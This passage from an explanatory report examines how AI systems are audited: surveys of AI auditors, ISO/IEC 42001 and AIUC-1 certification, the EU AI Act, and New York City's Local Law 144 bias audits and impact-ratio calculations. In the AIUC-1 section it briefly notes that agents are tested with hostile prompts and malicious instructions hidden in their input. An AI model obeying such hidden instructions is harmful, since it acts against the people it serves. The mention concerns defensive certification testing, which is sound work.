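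Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Two auditors could therefore follow their usual methods on the same hiring software and reach different conclusions. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair. "After I did some reading, I abandoned this idea," the auditor told Schiff and colleagues.

Paying clients did not always give auditors the data they needed. In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked access to data or technical details, while no first-party auditors did. These groups are tiny, but it is still surprising that contractors did no better than outsiders. Judging by the interviews, one reason is that many companies had no list of their models and did not know where their data was or how they had collected it. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits,"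 said one British auditor. Auditors with such clients spent much of their time helping them set up basic records.

The auditors gathered most of their information from data scientists, engineers, executives, lawyers and compliance staff, and seldom spoke to the public or to vulnerable groups. In the survey, 41% of auditors said it was critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two linked to evidence that they had done so. Confidentiality may explain part of that gap. Auditors who don't speak to these people can miss problems, such as the one ORCAA found in how HireVue handled very short answers.

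### Reports and measures of success

Of the 43 auditors asked in the survey for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and four linked to results. Yet 82% agreed in principle that auditors should publish their results or at least some documentation. Several blamed confidentiality agreements for the lack of disclosure, and O'Neil said that clients would not hire her if she insisted on it.

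Respondents also named the auditors they considered best, and everyone named more than once had published an audit. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini infer that publication does not reduce trust in an auditor. The evidence is weak, because respondents could hardly praise work they had not seen. Raji and Buolamwini were also among those named.

The interviewees almost always wrote a technical report, but rarely for anyone except the client. One suggested writing an internal report first and then editing it into a public version. Readers of the public version would not know what had been cut.

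Many interviewees had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had never considered the question. Others judged success by a finished report, a smaller gap between groups, higher revenue or a client that adopted their advice. Getting clients to adopt advice was hard. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said the company had not committed to fixing what they found.

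Auditors also found it hard to check whether an audit had done any good. One said that several of the systems she had audited were no longer in use, and that when she could return to one, the previous year's metrics were often out of date.

A financial auditor succeeds by giving the right opinion, even if the client dislikes it. Higher revenue and a smaller gap between groups are better measures of a consultant's success than an auditor's, because clients hire consultants to improve something.

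### Auditing or consulting

Many interviewees acknowledged that they might not be doing "true" auditing. Their contracts were often open-ended, and outside auditors hoped that an audit would lead to more work. Several also built models for clients to improve accuracy or reduce bias. An auditor who later assessed such a model would be judging their own work, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron.

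Schiff and colleagues conclude that most outside AI auditors did not yet meet three standards from financial auditing: independence, enough knowledge of the client's controls to gather good evidence, and open reporting. But they think it is too early to call this a failure. In their view, the field was in transition, with auditors turning vague laws into usable procedures and teaching companies to keep the records that a stricter audit would need.

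Some evidence supports this view. An internal auditor told the field-scan team that there were "literally no standards", whereas Schiff and colleagues' interviewees mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks. Many referred to the AI Act or NIST's risk management framework. However, an auditor can mention a standard without auditing against it. Most of the evidence also comes from auditors, who have an interest in describing their work as the foundation of something better.

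Experience also does not remove a conflict of interest. Many of Gujarat's pollution auditors were still reporting false readings after 13 years of mandatory audits, and auditing was a mature profession when Andersen approved Enron's accounts. I therefore expect AI auditors' methods and their clients' records to improve with practice, but practice alone is less likely to make auditors independent or their reports public, because clients often prefer a friendly auditor and a private report. Schiff and colleagues concede that the field will have failed if it continues to rely largely on consulting.

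### Credentials for auditors

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and many people in the field want to keep it that way. When asked to rank 13 proposals for regulation, 75 of the 152 survey respondents put formal accreditation of auditors last. Accreditation could become a formality, or exclude the journalists and campaigners who have exposed some of the worst systems. Yet 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Requiring audits without accrediting auditors is risky, because many companies would probably choose lenient ones.

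Private organisations have tried to fill the gap. ForHumanity trains people to apply its audit criteria. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme trains assessors and certifies AI products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a professional body that promotes common standards and good practice.

A credential from such an organisation can show that someone has studied the subject. It has less force than an accountant's licence because the law does not generally require AI auditors to have a credential. An auditor who lost theirs for approving a bad system could usually keep working.

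### The criterion audit

The criterion audit proposed by Lam and colleagues is a more detailed attempt to bring the discipline of financial auditing to AI. It has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and which parts of it the law or standard covers.
2. The company submits documents to show that it meets each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
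4. The auditor publishes a report with a finding on each criterion, an overall result and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed.

Lam and colleagues wrote sample criteria for bias audits of hiring tools. The company being audited must disclose impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group). It must also make someone accountable for the risk of unequal results and give that person influence over changes to the product. It must have assessed how the tool could cause bias.

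These parts can inform each other. For example, if the company's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of search results, the auditor should ask whether the company's definition of "selected" accounts for this. A calculation that counted everyone in the results as selected could show equal treatment even if most women appeared on page five.

The criteria are specific enough to check, but they set no minimum impact ratio. A tool that selected women at half the rate of men could pass if the company had calculated and disclosed the figure properly and met the other criteria. Lam and colleagues based the criteria on New York City's law on hiring tools, and they criticise that law for not requiring companies to reduce the bias they find.

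In the kind of audit Lam and colleagues describe, the company runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. They argue that this is efficient and keeps auditors from judging their own testing. But an auditor who watches staff repeat a calculation may catch an arithmetic mistake and still miss applicants whom the company left out of the data. Lam and colleagues accept that testing by the auditor, as in the pymetrics audit, may protect better against rubber-stamping.

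They also report that, in the market where their own company sold these audits, almost nothing stopped auditors from making their audits easy to pass. Companies could shop around for a favourable opinion, so an auditor with strict rules on independence risked losing business. They add that most auditors still learned on the job, and that the field had no accepted equivalent of the four opinions a financial auditor can give.

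### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many companies instead seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from, and the organisation must justify any it omits.

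A certifier reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Suppose a vendor of hiring software compares selection rates every quarter, and a manager reviews and records the results. The certifier can use those records as evidence that the management system works, but does not have to recalculate the rates, and the standard sets no minimum. If the manager saw an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, followed the procedure and recorded a reason for accepting it, the vendor could keep its certificate.

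The certificate therefore attests that the organisation had a management system that met the standard, and that the certifier saw evidence of staff using it. It does not attest that any product is fair, accurate, safe or legal. It covers only the scope stated on it, which may be one part of the business. Michael Power's criticism of auditors who check controls instead of conduct applies here, but certification can still be useful. A company like AstraZeneca, which had no complete list of its AI systems when its auditors arrived, would probably keep better records after preparing for certification.

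The standards bodies published rules for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. The rules cover what certifiers' staff must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. They supplement the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which already forbid certifiers from consulting for their clients. Certifiers started work before the AI-specific rules existed. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025.

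A national accreditation body can check the certifiers. Schellman, an American audit firm, says it was the first certifier that the US body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and a similar accreditation system did not prevent the failure at Ali Enterprises in Karachi.

### The accounting firms and AIUC-1

Large accounting firms have also entered the market. In August 2026 Deloitte expanded a service that combines advice and assurance on AI (Umesh, 2026, *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*). Offering both is not necessarily a conflict of interest, because a firm can advise one client and audit another. American accountants who give a formal opinion must follow their profession's independence rules. But firms also use "assurance" for reviews that end without a formal opinion, so a buyer needs to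 ask whether the service includes one.

The newest certificates involve tests of the AI itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, created the AIUC-1 standard. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against it, says an accredited auditor must review the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified. These requirements go well beyond those of ISO/IEC 42001.

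KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, put one of its own agents through the process. According to CFO Dive, the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or follow malicious instructions hidden in its input. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Since June 2026, buyers have been able to look up certified providers in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit.

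In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, an established report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy describes the certification as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, although the Professions Cloud wrote that the two organisations had "launched" it. In December the AICPA and its British partner body appointed an executive, Amy Pawlicki, to coordinate their work on AI, according to *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* (O'Bannon, 2026).

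An opinion on controls combined with direct tests of an agent would resemble a financial audit, which uses both kinds of check. The accountants would also hold licences that can be revoked. But Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners present the product as a review of business risk. Such a review is narrower than an ethics audit. Harm to a job applicant counts as a business risk if she is likely to sue or complain publicly, but most rejected applicants never learn enough to do either.

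AIUC's link to insurance could make it stricter, since an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes expensive damage. However, AIUC also benefits when more companies seek certificates. The companies involved also have overlapping roles. KPMG announced that it would join the group of security leaders who help shape AIUC-1, and an AIUC co-founder spoke of "a broader assurance relationship" with the firm. If KPMG began to audit other companies against AIUC-1, it would be a certificate holder, an adviser on the standard and an auditor at once.

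### Who must check high-risk AI in Europe

The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed expected the AI Act to create much of the demand for their work. The act, which came into force in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company can put a high-risk AI system on the EU market. But for most of these systems the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can do the assessment itself. The rest need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do this.

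| High-risk AI system | Who does the conformity assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as permitted forms of remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
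| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority replaces the notified body. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

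A vendor of hiring software will therefore check its own quality management and technical documents, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU law. In the terms used here, this is a first-party audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help the vendor prepare, but it does not prove compliance with the act.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's argument that such self-assessments do not provide enough oversight. They also object that the AI Act gives researchers and campaigners no right to the data or models they would need to check a provider's claims. They want a right of access like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act to cover high-risk AI.

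In the act's preamble, EU lawmakers justified relying on providers by writing that existing certifiers' experience was in product safety and that outside assessment of other AI systems should be limited at first. The field scan and the interviews support their doubts that there were enough qualified auditors. But auditors gain experience by auditing, and the act does not require vendors of hiring software to use them.

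## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City, unlike the European Union, requires an outside audit of some hiring software. *Local Law 144*, which the City Council passed in November 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. It was the first law in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers covered by the law must publish a fixed set of figures, whereas Pymetrics and HireVue had been free to negotiate what their auditors would examine.

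### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or other AI techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion, and the job must be tied to an office in the city. The law doesn't cover spam filters or spreadsheets. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, a tool that only screens applicants is covered even if a person makes the final choice, but software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is not.

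Which tools the law covers depends on the phrase "substantially assist or replace", which the Council left undefined. The department defined it in the rules it completed in April 2023, after two drafts and two public hearings. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

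Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and the résumé 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so it needs no audit, although a low score could still lead it to reject an applicant. Many recruiters look at a score and then read the résumé without assigning a weight to either, and it is hard to tell whether the law covers them.

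Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied how the law took shape and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Employers, auditors and civil-society groups had disagreed about how many tools the law should cover. According to a summary of the study's findings in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), industry lobbying influenced the definition of covered tools and helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out disability, age and pregnancy. The department said its changes to the definition in the second draft ensured "greater focus".

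Some changes in the final rules did not favour employers. The rules widened the list of computing techniques covered by the definition, and required auditors to report how many applicants they had left out because their race or sex was unknown. But a tool has to meet both parts of the definition, so the longer list makes no difference to an employer that gives a tool's score a third of the weight.

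### Who commissions the audit and who may do it

The employer is responsible for the audit, even though it usually rents the tool from a vendor. A vendor may commission one audit for many customers to share. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results and the date it starts using the tool in the jobs section of its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess.

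New York City's rules let applicants request another selection process but do not require employers to grant it, so an applicant who objects to a hiring tool may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes a right to "opt out" by making this request.

An auditor is not independent if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so these are second-party audits.

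The department does not approve or license auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A strict auditor who asks to see the vendor's code and every applicant's record could produce a report with the required figures, and so could a lenient one who accepts a spreadsheet of totals.

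An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a required notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might provide evidence for one.

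### How to calculate an impact ratio

If a tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advanced) by the highest selection rate of any group.

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rate is 50% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio is 50% ÷ 50% = 1 for men and 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8 for women.

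The women's ratio is exactly 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule, which pymetrics had promised to satisfy. US federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. If only 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. But the rule is not the legal test for discrimination, so the ratio alone does not prove whether an employer complied with the law.

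Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, such as 0.8, for the audits. According to the department's guidance, the law requires no particular action in response to the results, but employers must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination. A separate agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's discrimination law.

The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The pymetrics audit left out the combinations. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, a full audit contains up to 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations).

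Some of these ratios are unreliable because the groups are so small that a single decision can move them across the four-fifths line. The first sample audit in the city's rules covers 2,571 invented applicants, and only one of its 23 ratios is below 0.8. That ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Partly for this reason, auditors may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, they could omit the only low ratio in the audit. They must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could calculate the ratio. The rule affects some groups much more than others. In the audits that Wright and colleagues studied, employers had omitted about 20% of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

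### Tools that produce scores

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The city calls this share the scoring rate, and the auditor compares scoring rates in the same way as selection rates.

The median is a convenient cutoff, but few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate, but the published audit would not show this disparity. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report differences at every point in the range of scores, which would reveal it.

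The city's sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has much lower ratios than its first example, including 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men. The city presents these as ordinary results to publish and does not suggest that the employer should change or abandon the tool.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race. The auditor has to leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. The department does not allow auditors to guess the missing information, for example from applicants' names. This avoids wrong guesses, but it means the published ratio may describe only some of the people the tool assessed.

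Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could change the result. They assumed that everyone of unknown sex belonged to the group in question, and then considered the two extremes, in which either none or all of them had advanced. If *s* members of a group are known to have advanced, *n* are known to have applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the group's true selection rate lies between

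*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If the men's selection rate stays at 50%, adding 20 applicants of unknown sex gives the following results.

| Assumption about the 20 people | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the rules require | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All are women and none advanced | 40/120 = 33% | 0.67 |
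| All are women and all advanced | 60/120 = 50% | 1.00 |

The published ratio of 0.8 could therefore reflect anything from a clear failure of the four-fifths rule to complete equality. The 20 people would probably include both men and women, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is extreme. Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

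An employer knows whether an applicant advanced even when it doesn't know the applicant's sex. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to also publish the selection rate for people with missing demographic information. This would rule out some of the extreme cases with little extra work.

### Why few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, including those obtained through follow-up emails. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

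Many employers use software to screen applicants, so these numbers look very low. But the researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the law's definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or have decided to break the law.

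Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when the public cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit was required to publish one. Outsiders can count the employers that have published an audit, but not those that should have and did not, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software was not the kind of tool the law covered. Some of these employers may well have been right, but outsiders could not check.

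Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the study may not describe warehouses, restaurants or other employers of lower-paid workers. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Even without these limits, outsiders could not infer a rate of violations from missing audits.

### Audits that employers paid for but did not publish

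Employers have a reason to keep a bad result private. The law does not require them to improve a tool with a low ratio, but a rejected applicant could use a published ratio in a lawsuit. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer that the city's fines are a smaller risk than a lawsuit.

Wright and colleagues report that several auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had clients that paid for a required audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were that low. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit showing low ratios in two areas, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

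This evidence is indirect, since nobody can compare the published audits with all the unpublished ones. The auditors were also speaking from memory, and people who sell audits may tend to think that tools need them. Still, the explanation fits the employers' incentives well. A regulator could test it by requiring auditors to submit every completed audit, published or not.

The federal pressure that made employers nervous may also be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. If federal agencies follow that argument, employers may be more willing to publish low ratios but have less reason to improve them. Applicants could still bring private lawsuits.

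### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, with each audit covering one tool used for one type of job. They spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. The city kept no central list, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which deleted the earlier results.

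In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons of racial groups or of combinations of race and sex, so an audit that only compared men with women would have missed them. In about 40% of the sets of results with low ratios, a non-white group advanced or scored well at less than four fifths of the white rate, while the rest had no clear pattern.

The figures depended heavily on choices that readers could not check. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as auditors are supposed to. Auditors had interpreted the rules differently and sometimes divided by another group's rate, which can hide a low ratio. If three groups advance at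 rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 when the auditor divides by the highest rate but 0.9 with the second highest.

Employers may also rely on data a vendor has pooled from many customers, provided that they have contributed their own data or have never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each, while the tenth advances 50 men and 20 women. The women's ratio in the pooled data is 0.94, and all ten employers can publish it. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.4, but a woman applying there would see the published 0.94.

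Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers had posted audits of HireVue's tools with what appeared to be the same results. They could not establish why. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which the rules permit.

If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use "test data" instead, and the city has set no standards for it. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. When an auditor draws everyone's score at random from the same range, every group will do about equally well whatever the real tool does, so the resulting ratios contain no information about discrimination.

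Companies sometimes drew sweeping conclusions from such audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic information for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This looks like audit washing, and the law makes it easier by requiring an audit without defining success.

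### Two ways to count low ratios

About 2% of the results in the first study fell below the four-fifths line of 0.8, compared with 53% in the second. Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted.

| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | July to November 2023 | July 2023 to November 2024 |
| Audits found | 18 reports, 13 of them unique | 44 reports containing 116 audits |
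| What they counted | Individual ratios | Audits with at least one low ratio |
| Results below 0.8 | 9 of 386 ratios (2%) | 53% of audits |

An audit can contain up to 23 ratios, and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53%. If 20 ratios each had an independent 3% chance of being low, about 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The nine low ratios in the smaller study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 unique reports. The larger study also covered another year and searched more widely, so the tools may have differed.

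Neither figure measures the share of hiring tools that discriminate. The 2% makes the tools look fairer because each audit contains many ratios, including those of the most-selected groups, which are always 1. The 53% makes them look worse because some low ratios in small groups arise by chance. Both figures also leave out the audits that employers never published.

### The state's audit of the city

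Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report in December 2025 on the city's enforcement of the law. His staff examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about these tools in that period (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's general helpline to see what happened to complaints, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the person who answered one call told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

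Even with a working helpline, few applicants would have known what to complain about. If an employer never tells an applicant about a tool, she has no reason to think it rejected her. A complaint-based system works better for problems people can see, such as a shop refusing a refund.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The department had not investigated these and might have rejected them, but the size of the difference suggests that the first review was superficial. The department had not followed its own written procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

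The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. The review therefore could not find employers that had wrongly published nothing, a more serious fault that would be harder to detect.

The department had never been well placed to do this work. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described the agency's approach as "education-first" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The agency also regulates many other things, and one set of proposed penalties covered hiring algorithms, captions in cinemas and the sale of foie gras.

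In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, because the department declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to study why there were so few complaints, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations in the Comptroller's report. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help in reviewing audits.

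Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Their firm would benefit if employers expected stricter enforcement, but their account of the Comptroller's findings agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures. They also report that the city could already pursue violations without waiting for complaints, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. If the Comptroller was right, the agency chose to wait for complaints, though limited staff may have influenced that choice.

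### New officials in 2026

The city's attitude has since changed. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The mayor gave the department more money and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

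The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, but Levine has also concentrated on personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In their August review of AI employment law, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still highlighted the Comptroller's report from the previous December as the development under Local Law 144.

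The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. Hoodline reported in May that a separate bill would create a city office for AI with an online complaint portal. The portal would help people who already suspect a violation, but to find undisclosed tools, the department would have to ask employers which software they use and how much weight they give it.

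### What the law achieved

The law did make new information public. Before 2023, readers had to accept a legal agreement to see ORCAA's report on HireVue, and the report contained no standard set of results to compare with other products. Thirty-one organisations posted figures under Local Law 144, and anyone could read them. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random test data and the impossible ratios only because the law had required organisations to publish their figures. The researchers have since released their whole collection so that others can check it.

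The law also created a market for auditors. At least 11 firms had carried out published audits by November 2024. Eticas, a firm in this market, has developed software to help employers comply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the software and the problems they found in the law. Wright and colleagues see the law as a chance to experiment with auditing methods, and other governments can learn from its mistakes. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of a city acting without a broad national law.

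There is also a reasonable case for having no pass mark. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would have counted the result for Native American women in the city's example (7 out of 17) as a failure and given companies another reason to choose data that produced a good number. Disclosure could work without a threshold if applicants avoided employers with poor results, or if employers chose vendors with better ones.

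But this requires applicants to find and understand the results. Trained students often could not find them in half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. Employers can compare vendors more easily, but there is no good evidence yet on whether they do. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has failed to create an effective auditing system.

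Several fixes would be fairly simple. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. The city could also extend the definition of a covered tool to include any score that an employer uses in deciding whom to advance, which would remove most of the uncertainty about who is covered. That would increase costs for employers that make little use of such scores, but the city could then tell whether an employer without an audit needed one.

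### What the audits leave out of "fairness"

An impact ratio measures fairness by comparing how often groups advance. This is only one of several competing definitions of fairness, and the city applies it only to race and sex. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have compared applicants by age, so it could easily have missed the problem. It would not have covered disability either.

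The impact ratio does not show why groups advance at different rates. A tool could mark down every applicant with a Black-sounding name and still have equal selection rates if the Black applicants at that employer were better qualified. It could also have unequal rates without reacting to names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes pairs of invented profiles that differ only in name, so if the decision changes, the name caused the change.

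The audit also does not cover whether the tool measures anything useful. Consumer Reports mentions a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for English competence. If the software made this mistake equally often for every race and sex, its impact ratios would still be excellent. Lam and colleagues, who have audited tools under this law, argue that mathematical tests alone cannot capture the effects of algorithmic bias or prevent discrimination.

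A rejected applicant who finds the audit can learn how often the tool advanced people of her race and sex, though the data may come from other companies. She is also entitled to know which characteristics the tool assessed and what type of data it collected. But the law does not entitle her to see her own score, learn the reason for it or have a person reconsider it.

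## The Dutch student-grant algorithm and public-sector audits

Unlike job applicants, who can try another employer, Dutch students can apply only to their government for a student grant. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays those grants, scored students on the risk that they were claiming too much, and its staff used the scores to help decide whose homes to visit.

### How DUO chose whom to check

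Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home, even if they stay with relatives or friends. Some claimed to live elsewhere while still living with their parents. Members of parliament asked about this misuse in 2009, and DUO and local fraud investigators then developed a risk profile with three criteria:

- Vocational students scored higher than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than university students.
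- Younger students scored higher than older ones.
- Students scored higher if they lived close to their parents.

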